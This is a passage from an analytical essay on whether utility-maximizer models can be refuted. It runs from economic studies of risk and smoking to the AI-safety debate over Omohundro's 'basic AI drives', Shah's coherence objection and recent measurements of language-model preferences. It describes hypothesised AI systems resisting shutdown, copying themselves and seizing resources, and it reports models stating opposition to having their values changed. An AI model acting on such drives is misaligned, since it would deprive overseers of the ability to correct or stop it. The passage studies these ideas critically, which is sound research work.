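When earlier estimates are used for gains, prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its completeness. Disappointment aversion loses nearly all of its completeness, although it had fitted the data slightly better than expected utility. The earlier estimates also make prospect theory far more restrictive. For gains, the formula alone scores 0.14 on Einsiedler's scale, which differs from that of Fudenberg and colleagues, and the formula with the earlier estimates scores 0.96. Most of prospect theory's restrictiveness therefore comes from the estimates.

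For losses, all three theories with earlier estimates predict worse than guessing halfway between the prizes. Einsiedler traces much of this to the two largest lotteries, where people disliked risk more than the usual formula allows. Other economists have proposed formulas that can fit this result by letting attitudes to risk change with the size of the stakes. Testing whether they predict better than the usual formula would require new lotteries, with the parameters chosen beforehand.

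### The smallest change of taste

Some broadened models can fit any data, so their area is 1 and Selten's measure doesn't help. It is more useful to ask, as Abi Adams, Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford did, how much tastes have to change before such a model fits.

On Monday the fruit shopper bought five kilos of pears when five kilos of apples cost $5 less, so the pears were worth at least $5 more to her. On Tuesday the apples were worth at least $5 more to her. If a dollar is worth the same to her on both days, the difference in value between the two baskets changed by at least $10. A change in her taste for pears alone can explain both purchases, but only if pears lost at least $2 a kilo in value to her overnight.

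*Prices versus Preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues 2013, revised 2015) applied this approach to British tobacco purchases in the 1980s and 1990s, letting the extra utility from tobacco shift from year to year while the rest of the utility function stayed the same. Such shifts can fit any series of prices and purchases in which the amount of tobacco is different every year, so a perfect fit proves nothing. The economists looked for the smallest shifts that would fit the data. They found statistically significant differences by education in how much people were willing to pay for a little more tobacco, and the tastes of more educated groups had moved further away from it.

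This gives economists who believe in changing tastes some of the discipline that Stigler and Becker thought they lacked, because they have to report how large a change they need. That size is a minimum, so tastes may have changed more and prices may have mattered less. It also depends on how we add up shifts in different years and on assuming that only the taste for tobacco changed.

An economist who followed Becker could accept the estimates and still deny that tastes had changed. If educated smokers paid more attention to the health risks, the full price of a cigarette rose for them by more than the tax increase. If they had already been cutting down, their stock of past smoking was smaller, which would also make them willing to pay less. Data on tobacco purchases alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a survey of what smokers believed about the risks in each year might.

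## The utility-maximizer model of advanced AI and the objection that it fits anything, 2008 to 2019

Economists can fit a utility function to choices people have already made and check it against later choices. In the 2000s, writers who worried about advanced AI could not do this, because the systems they had in mind had not been built. They argued that any sufficiently capable system would choose whatever had the highest expected utility under some utility function, and that we could predict some of its behavior from this alone. Critics soon objected to this maximizer model, as others had to Becker's, that it could fit anything.

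### The chess robot and the off switch

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could cause harm. According to a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicted that unless people designed the robot very carefully, it would fight attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave a fuller account of the first part of the reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017). Put together, the argument has four steps:

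1. An agent whose choices are inconsistent can lose resources and get nothing in return.
2. A capable agent will avoid such losses.
3. It will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Most expected-utility maximizers will acquire resources and resist interference.

Omohundro illustrated inconsistent preferences with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy with no gain by their own standards. Yudkowsky imagined a man who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky called this a dominated strategy, because another strategy (keeping the first slice) does strictly better.

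Omohundro thought that competition pushes firms and animals to remove such weaknesses only when rivals are already exploiting them. He expected an AI system that could rewrite its own program to look for every weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Yudkowsky accepted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but thought that a machine much more intelligent than us would at least look consistent, because we couldn't spot its mistakes.

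The step from consistency to expected utility relies on theorems like the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's ranking of gambles obeys a few axioms, including transitivity and independence, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the general idea of such results is that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky said his own examples were only intuitive reasons to expect such theorems to exist, not proofs.

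One of these examples was a simpler version of Allais's gambles. If a coin lands heads, a woman gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million for certain when a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million when it is set to B. Before the toss, then, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. When the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Yudkowsky thought this showed the cost of violating the independence axiom. But if she had foreseen her change of mind, she would have had no reason to pay the first penny, so her preferences don't have to cost her money.

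Omohundro supported the last step with a few observations. A chess robot cannot win games once it is switched off, so it will rank being switched off very low. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. A system will also usually protect its utility function, since a book-loving agent that acquired a desire to burn books would destroy what it now values. He allowed some exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a desire to take revenge, even at a loss to itself, in order to deter attackers. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), he called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

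In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found these arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built a mathematical model of them. In their model, an agent may take resources from a region it cares nothing about if those resources help it do better elsewhere. This would be bad for anyone living in that region. The result depends on the agent having a use for the resources and not caring what happens in the region. Both conditions concern what is in the utility function, so knowing only that the agent maximizes one isn't enough to predict this behavior.

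### Three coins poorer

Suppose an agent starts in state A with ten coins. It can stay there, or pay one coin a step to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. It goes round once and stops at A with seven coins.

If utility depends only on the final state and the number of coins left, and more coins are better, then

U(A, 10) > U(A, 7).

The agent could have stayed at A with ten coins. No utility function of this kind makes the circuit the agent's best choice, however much the agent likes or dislikes A, B and C.

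Now let utility depend on the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions. We can write down a function that gives 1 to the trajectory

(A, 10) → (B, 9) → (C, 8) → (A, 7)

and 0 to every other. The circuit is now the best thing the agent can do, and keeping all ten coins is worth nothing. This is a trivial rationalization of the kind we could give the fruit shopper. It also satisfies the axioms about gambles, because an agent with this utility function simply prefers whichever gamble makes that trajectory more likely.

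Forbidding utility functions over trajectories altogether would be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the joking example of an airline that boasts of exploiting a passenger who flew away and came home again. The passenger isn't worried about ending up where she started, because she wanted the trip.

A function over trajectories can also rule out some behavior. Suppose a tourist with ten coins values each new place at two coins and ending the day at home, in A, at two coins. Staying at home gives her a total of 12. One circuit leaves her with seven coins, two new places worth four and the two for being home, which makes 13. Stopping at C would give her 12, and a second circuit would leave her with 10. We can therefore predict that she will go round exactly once, and that she will stay at home if the fare rises from one coin a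 step to two. We couldn't predict her response to the new fare from a trivial rationalization of her trip.

Yudkowsky had noticed part of the problem. He wrote in a footnote that his pizza example assumes the man prefers more money to less, and suggested that anyone who objected could think of the wasted time instead. The assumption about money is sensible for most people and probably for many machines, but it isn't one of the axioms.

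### A robot that twitches

The AI researcher Rohin Shah turned the point into a general objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018). An agent's policy tells us which action it would take after any history, meaning everything that has happened so far. For any policy at all, Shah defined

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

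An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most it can get. Every policy therefore maximizes some utility function.

The construction needs a small repair if the agent can stop running. Suppose a policy switches the agent off at the third step, but would keep it running for seven more steps if it missed that moment. The agent scores 3 by following the policy. If it disobeys only at the third step, it scores 2 for the first two steps, 0 for the third and 7 for the rest, or 9 in total. Giving 0 for every step after the first disobedience fixes this, because disobeying at the third step then yields only 2. Shah assumed that the agent runs forever, in which case the problem doesn't arise.

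He gave three examples of agents that fit the maximizer model without appearing to want anything. One is a robot that constantly twitches, another always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and a third follows a randomly generated list of actions. There is no particular way to exploit them, since they have no preferences. They could even be intelligent in some sense. A twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to decide what to do.

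So if utility can be defined over histories, the fact that an AI system maximizes utility does not imply that it has goals or that it is dangerous. Shah later added that when an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity, which means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. It would be very surprising if we could deduce from this that a machine will take over the world.

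The same construction weakens another common argument, that a powerful maximizer will cause a catastrophe if its utility function is even slightly wrong. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error causes no catastrophe. Shah thought the warning made sense only for a system that already has goals, and only when the error concerns something important, such as what people care about.

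Shah concluded that arguments for danger can't be based on the theorems alone and have to use facts about the people or processes that build AI, which was a narrower claim than some readers took him to be making. He agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and a year later wrote that people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals. He also expected a system that contains an explicit utility function to have goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He accepted that a slightly incorrect goal could lead to disaster.

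Shah's objection leaves much of Omohundro's argument intact. As Shah pointed out, Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro began with goals and argued that a system would become a maximizer to pursue them. The objection refutes only the reverse argument, from maximization to goals.

### Never the same state twice

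The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over gambles with known odds, most of which it will never be offered. But someone watching an AI system sees a series of actions taken over time with imperfect information. In February 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked what it would mean for such behavior to be incoherent. He considered two definitions, one in which outcomes are states (snapshots of the world) and one in which they are trajectories.

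If outcomes are trajectories, no sequence of actions is incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. Treating outcomes as states lets us condemn the agent that pays to go in circles, but we then also have to condemn some reasonable ambitions. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier years might be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who think some acts are wrong whatever their results also care about more than the state of the world at the end.

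Ngo argued that the definition in terms of states rules out very little. An agent can do anything and still satisfy the definition if it is indifferent between all states, or if it has strange enough beliefs, such as a conviction that the third trip to B will bring a fortune. Also, no agent ever returns to exactly the same state, since an agent that comes back to A is older and remembers B and C. We call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting it a second later only because we ignore the difference that the memory of the first offer makes.

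A commenter answered the worry about indifference by pointing out that exact ties are rare. If we draw the utility of each outcome at random from a continuous range, the chance that any two are equal is zero. Strange beliefs and unrepeatable states are harder to exclude. Ngo thought we would have to describe outcomes by the features people consider important and require the agent's beliefs to be reasonable. These conditions are too vague for a theorem. He concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict how AI systems will behave and talk instead about how goal-directed they are, which is more openly a matter of judgment.

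I think this gives up too much.

The fruit shopper never faced the same state twice either, but her choices could still contradict each other once an economist decided to treat Monday's and Tuesday's pears as the same good. Ngo did show that somebody has to choose the description, using what they know about the agent, because the theorem can't supply it.

One early reply proposed choosing how to describe outcomes by asking which differences matter to the processes that shape AI systems. Suppose a robot twitches in a random pattern, and the choice of pattern makes no difference to its designers or training process. All trajectories that differ only in the pattern then count as the same outcome, so no utility function over outcomes can favor the robot's own pattern over the rest. This test resembles Broome's limit on redescription, but it depends on whether a difference matters to whatever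 shapes the agent, while Broome's depends on whether the difference could justify a preference. Ngo answered that the proposal relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that, given those facts, arguments about coherence don't add much.

### Maps and chess programs

Some of Shah's first critics thought he had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. Yudkowsky had expected only systems optimized by strong, general pressures to look coherent, not every powerful system. He estimated a 75% probability that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's future would have undergone such pressures, so he was not presenting this as a theorem. Shah replied that many readers had come away with the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky meant it, and that it needed correcting.

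A critical review of Shah's post accepted its central argument. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that expected-utility maximization is the right way to model a goal-directed agent. This claim is more defensible, but the reviewer admitted that it achieves little without further restrictions on the utility function, and wanted researchers to look for such restrictions.

The reviewer disagreed more strongly with the suggestion that we could avoid the danger by building AI without goals. Protecting people from a hostile AI system would require long and sophisticated plans, and the reviewer thought that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without trying to acquire resources or protect itself. The reviewer answered that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally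 intelligent system would build its own and discover that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system can know that resources would be useful for some purpose without having that purpose.

Commenters also compared Omohundro's robot with real chess programs. These had become far better than any human player, but no one had seen them shut down other programs to get more computing power. This is weak evidence against Omohundro, because those programs searched only over chess moves, which don't include actions affecting other programs or an off switch.

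One commenter described how a chess program might shut down other programs without planning to. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close some programs to free up space. Suppose a chess program learns to search very widely early in a game, which fills the memory. If the operating system then closes other programs, the chess program can search further and win more often, so training reinforces the habit. The chess program would never represent the other programs, but someone watching from outside could easily say that it wanted their memory.

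### Running the program again

The most useful reply came from another reviewer, who objected that Shah's phrase "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" (EU is expected utility) was badly misleading. We can always make it true by inventing an uninteresting notion of outcomes, but in real cases we usually know which resources are scarce, and this makes it possible for the maximizer model to fail. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently. If we work out how it should swim on that assumption and turn out to be wrong, we have learned something about bacteria. This is a good answer to Hodgson's complaint that a theory which covers everything from bacteria to bears explains nothing.

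The reviewer added that the trick with histories works less well when we specify everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. Shah conceded this and wrote that in such a case the claim that the system maximizes expected utility "is not vacuous".

A policy specifies what the agent would do after any history, but Shah's construction assumes a fixed world in which each action leads to one known result. Counterfactual behavior can also include what the agent would choose if its actions had different results or if it faced different odds.

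Suppose the agent that went round the circle is a computer program. We save a copy of it at A with ten coins and run the copy three times from that state. In each run we offer it a choice between two trajectories, each with its own button, and make sure it knows which trajectory each button leads to.

| Choice offered | Trajectory chosen |
|---|---|
| Go round once, or stay at A | Go round once |
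| Stay at A, or stop at B | Stay at A |
| Stop at B, or go round once | Stop at B |

If the program isn't indifferent between these trajectories, its choices form a cycle that no single run could reveal. No utility function over the three trajectories then fits those choices, even though each trajectory describes every step and every coin.

A defender of the model could still count the offer as part of the trajectory, much as Maurice split staying at home into two outcomes. The concession therefore makes the model refutable only if we decide in advance not to count the offer. But it does remove one of Ngo's difficulties, because we can restart a program from the same state as often as we like, whereas a shopper can't return to Monday morning with her memory erased.

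Shah thought the concession made little difference to his main point. If we know only that a future system is intelligent, we don't know what it would choose in any of these runs, and we can't deduce it from a theorem. He said he might change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. The reviewer accepted that the theorems don't rule out useful AI tools that lack goals, and thought the two of them basically agreed. To predict from the maximizer model that a particular system will resist being switched off, we have to find out how it ranks being switched off against the alternatives, and whether that ranking stays the same when the alternatives change.

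## Restricting what an AI may be said to want, 2019 to 2026

Shah showed in 2018 that every AI system, even a robot that only twitches, maximizes some utility function if the function can be defined over whole histories. Anyone who wanted to predict something from the maximizer model therefore had to say which utility functions a real system could have, and why. Some writers restricted what a function could assign utility to, and others looked for pressures that would push a system towards ordinary goals. Researchers have since measured how well utility functions predict what actual systems do.

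### Four states and six histories

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished in 2021 between wanting the world to end up a certain way and wanting things done in a certain way. A warehouse robot that cares only about how many boxes are on the shelves tonight will lie to its manager if lying gets more boxes there. A robot that also cares about honesty may accept fewer boxes to avoid lying. The maximizer model rules out a good deal of behavior for the first robot, such as using up resources only to end up where it started. It rules out much less for the second, which may also care about how it gets there.

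Byrnes thought a powerful system would need some goals about the future, since it's hard to invent a new technology without steering towards a result. But he thought it could have other goals too. His argument is a good reason to expect goals about the future, but not to assume that a system has no others.

In the same year Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many settings, most goals give a system reason to keep its options open. The result depends on what reward attaches to. Suppose a system chooses whether to stay on or let someone switch it off, and then presses one of three buttons. The buttons lead to three different final states if the system is on and do nothing if it is off, so there are four possible final states. If we draw a value for each state at random from the same continuous range, each is equally likely to be the best, so the system should stay on in three cases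 out of four.

If the values attach to histories of actions, there are six histories, because in the mathematics a system that is off still "presses" a button, although nothing happens. Three begin with the system being switched off, so it should stay on only half the time.

Turner's theorem counts goals and doesn't rule out any behavior. We can use the count to predict what a system will do only if training produces goals in roughly the same proportions. The theorem also concerns systems that choose perfectly. Developers reward language models partly for how they do things, such as staying polite or refusing a dangerous request, so we can't assume that reward is assigned to states.

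An online discussion of utility maximizers, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more*, considers two other restrictions, that a system's preferences stay the same over time and that they survive tiny changes in its surroundings. The first would exclude a system that a trader could exploit because it wants red apples in odd hours and green ones in even hours. But it would not exclude a chess program whose utility function lists its favorite move in each position, so a weak program would count as equally good a maximizer as a strong one. One reply proposed requiring a goal about some future state of the world, such as having won. Another commenter doubted the apple example because people who buy food every day aren't being exploited either.

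### A muddled assistant

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay with the joke about the airline, accepted that any behavior is possible for a utility maximizer, but argued that pressure towards consistency can still make some behavior more likely. She also argued that the preferences a system really has matter more than those an observer could invent for it.

In her example, a software assistant signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep his money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

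Grace expected that becoming more consistent would leave a system much as it was, only less conflicted. For example, a system that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones would be more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a strong desire for some intricate sequence of trades. This prediction would be wrong if systems usually acquired stranger goals as they became more consistent.

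It is unclear how strong the pressure towards coherent preferences is. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a system that reforms itself has to notice the inconsistency, lose enough to care, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Its makers might correct the inconsistency instead. Grace pointed out that humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years.

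Ngo objected that nobody could yet say what a system's real preferences are independently of its behavior. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points are related to real health, but a surgeon would not get far by trying to design an artificial liver that maximizes them. Shah mostly agreed with Grace about systems that already care about something fairly simple. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything at all, which she had not tried to prove.

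### The egg and the wedding album

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems proves that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility, though people often cited them as proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which axioms an expected-utility maximizer satisfies, but not what happens to an agent that violates them. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options.

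That assumption is the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

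Such a gap could cost her money. She might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still take the album, but she must then refuse the egg. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this rule protects her without ever requiring her to act against a preference. Yet no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents her preferences.

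An observer could still find a utility function over trajectories by giving a low value to "the egg, after turning down the egg and a dollar". This is how Maurice made his choices consistent. Thornley's argument therefore weakens the useful version of the maximizer model, in which the outcomes are things like eggs and dollars, but not the trivial version. It shows that avoiding losses isn't enough reason to expect advanced systems to have no gaps in their preferences, though it doesn't show that they will have them.

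### Evidence from the moon

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky was right to rely so heavily on utility theory. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because people had gone to the moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions, not for evidence in general.

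Yudkowsky said few advance predictions came from utility theory, because people had already noticed most of what it implies. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, whose implication that people enjoy sex impresses nobody. Utility theory implies that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. He offered one advance prediction about AI, that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by their value and likelihood, and use the result to divide resources between competing plans.

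Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and must reason from them as well as we can. He argued that refusing to do so would mean relying on some other theory without admitting it. He added that he would speak with more confidence if the subject were thermodynamics.

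Ngo made the stronger case in this exchange. The regulation example assumes only that people want money and can think of loopholes. The families in West Bengal who washed their hands more before monitoring began would be better evidence than the moon landing, though the prediction that they would do so relied on assumptions about habit as well as on maximization.

A commenter later gave an example closer to what Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, and doing both at once can waste energy. The commenter predicted that we can assign a value to each substance in a cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. This resembles Afriat's theorem, which says that some utility function fits a person's purchases if the preferences they reveal don't form a circle. If a cell broke the rule, the commenter expected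 biologists to find that it was doing something useful they had overlooked. If they found nothing, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory". Becker made no such concession about Broadway theaters. Ngo thought that collecting more examples like this was one of the best ways to settle the disagreement.

### A mouse that always turns left

Instead of asking whether a system has a goal, we can ask how much a goal helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea, which they took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a number. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which contains cheese, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese −1. They predict each move d with probability proportional to

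e^(βU(d)),

where β says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. This is the most random behavior that would earn a given average utility, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They choose the β that predicts best and compute

average log of the predicted probability − log(1/number of moves).

The best prediction for this mouse is an 80% chance of running towards the cheese. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and a coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it.

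A mouse that always turns left, regardless of where the cheese is, finds the cheese half the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, so it scores 0 for goal-directedness. If utility may depend on the move itself, the same mouse can be described as wanting to turn left, and it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every system whose behavior isn't random gets the maximum score if it may have any utility function over its own actions. They therefore leave actions out of the utility function, and warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

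The subtraction gives credit for predicting better than chance, much as Selten's measure gives a theory credit for what it rules out. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, a perfect agent's score for that goal fell, because the goal had become easier to reach. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest squares and so appeared to want those in particular.

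The researcher still has to choose what the goal may be about. If the mouse is after water and nobody records where the water is, it may get a low score even though it is pursuing a goal. The same system can also score differently in different situations.

### Parrots, property and preference cycles

With language models, researchers can fix the outcomes before asking for choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Each outcome appeared in many pairs, so a model's choices could be inconsistent. Random choices would produce a cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets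 formed a cycle.

The researchers then gave each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose x over y and y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. Such functions predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for larger models.

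Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. The results for Omohundro's drives were mixed. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Omohundro would expect, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues inferred these preferences from the models' answers to questions, and did not claim that the models resist being changed.

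They also found that larger models increasingly discount the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gradually. This fits badly with the picture of growing consistency. Suppose a model divides the value of money that arrives in n months by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at $938. If both payments are pushed back a year, to 12 and 18 months from now, it values them at $455 and $536 and prefers to wait for the larger one. If it applies the same rule after the year has passed, it will change its mind and prefer the $1,000, like Gruber and Köszegi's smoker.

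The results also depend on how researchers treat inconsistent answers. A model that always picks the first option reverses its choice when the order changes. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, which makes such a model look indifferent. The test in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts the same answers as violations of completeness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that varying answers aren't irrational by themselves. Researchers still have to decide how lopsided the answers must be to count as a preference.

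### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubted that one ranking with some noise explains these choices. They gave seven models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

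The main test requires more than an absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all combinations of model and task failed, and varying the wording and the order of the options did not explain the failures.

But the condition assumes that all utilities are equally noisy, which makes it too strict for the model in *Utility Engineering*. If A has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 10, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, the model predicts that B will be chosen over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 64% of the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman are a more serious problem. Under the model, an outcome with a higher mean should always win more than half the time, so differences in noise can't explain a real cycle.

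Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model switches between several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Adding rankings makes it easier to fit the data, so they tested the idea on choices they had held back. Several rankings often predicted these choices better than one. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. Human answers to the dilemmas needed between two and three.

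Qwen 2.5 14B needed more than four rankings for half-lives, which are a matter of fact, so needing several rankings could reflect muddled knowledge. The same may be true of the moral questions, where Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models have plural values.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports another set of tests, which found few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. Sen's dinner guest violates a similar condition out of politeness, but no one has yet offered as good a reason for the models' violations.

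### Writing for a favorite cause

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured how seven models ranked religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing whether it was written for a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome.

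| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---:|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

A harmful cause made the models write worse, so they could evidently vary the quality of their writing, but their own rankings made no detectable difference to it. If a model wanted the outcomes it ranked highly, it should have tried harder to win when those outcomes were at stake.

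A defender could say that the models want to do every task well and care much less about the prize. That may be true, but it adds a goal about how the model works to a utility function that was supposed to concern outcomes. The added goal also resembles the unseen costs that Becker postulated when people passed up a good opportunity. To test the defender's claim, researchers could give the models a task on which doing well for the user and winning the preferred outcome require different answers.

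### Wrong in the same way or a new way each time

People who fear that an AI system will pursue the wrong goal expect its mistakes to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether they do. They usually asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its squared error of 16 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

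They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was random. In larger Qwen3 models, this share was smaller on easy questions but the same or larger on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it groups questions by how long models reason about them, and harder questions take longer. Hägele and colleagues had partly dealt with this by comparing long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were more random but about equally accurate.

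A model can become less erratic even as random error makes up a larger share of its total error. If its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 16 to 4, both kinds of error have shrunk, but the random share has risen from 50% to 80%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the researchers of switching between this technical sense of incoherence, the random share of error, and the ordinary one. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* presents an earlier version of the idea, and a commenter on it noticed that this version makes a thermostat highly coherent.

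The measure also compares answers with the right answer rather than with a goal. A person can make a systematic error without wanting anything unusual, as when a student always misremembers the same date, and can act unpredictably in pursuit of a constant goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support the claim that failures will resemble accidents better than the claim that they will be less like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

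### Becker's smokers and trained machines

Writers on AI have usually drawn the parallel with economics in general, as in Ngo's question to Yudkowsky, although the parallel with Becker is quite close. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the criticism of rational choice theory from people to AI, and argues that utility functions neglect values that may have no common scale.

| | Becker's economics | The maximizer model |
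|---|---|---|
| Claim that nothing could refute | Everyone maximizes something | Every AI system maximizes something |
| Addition that fits any behavior | Unseen costs and unmeasured stocks | Utility over whole histories |
| Restriction that gives it content | Stable preferences and a fixed rule for the stock | Goals about future states, or outcomes listed beforehand |
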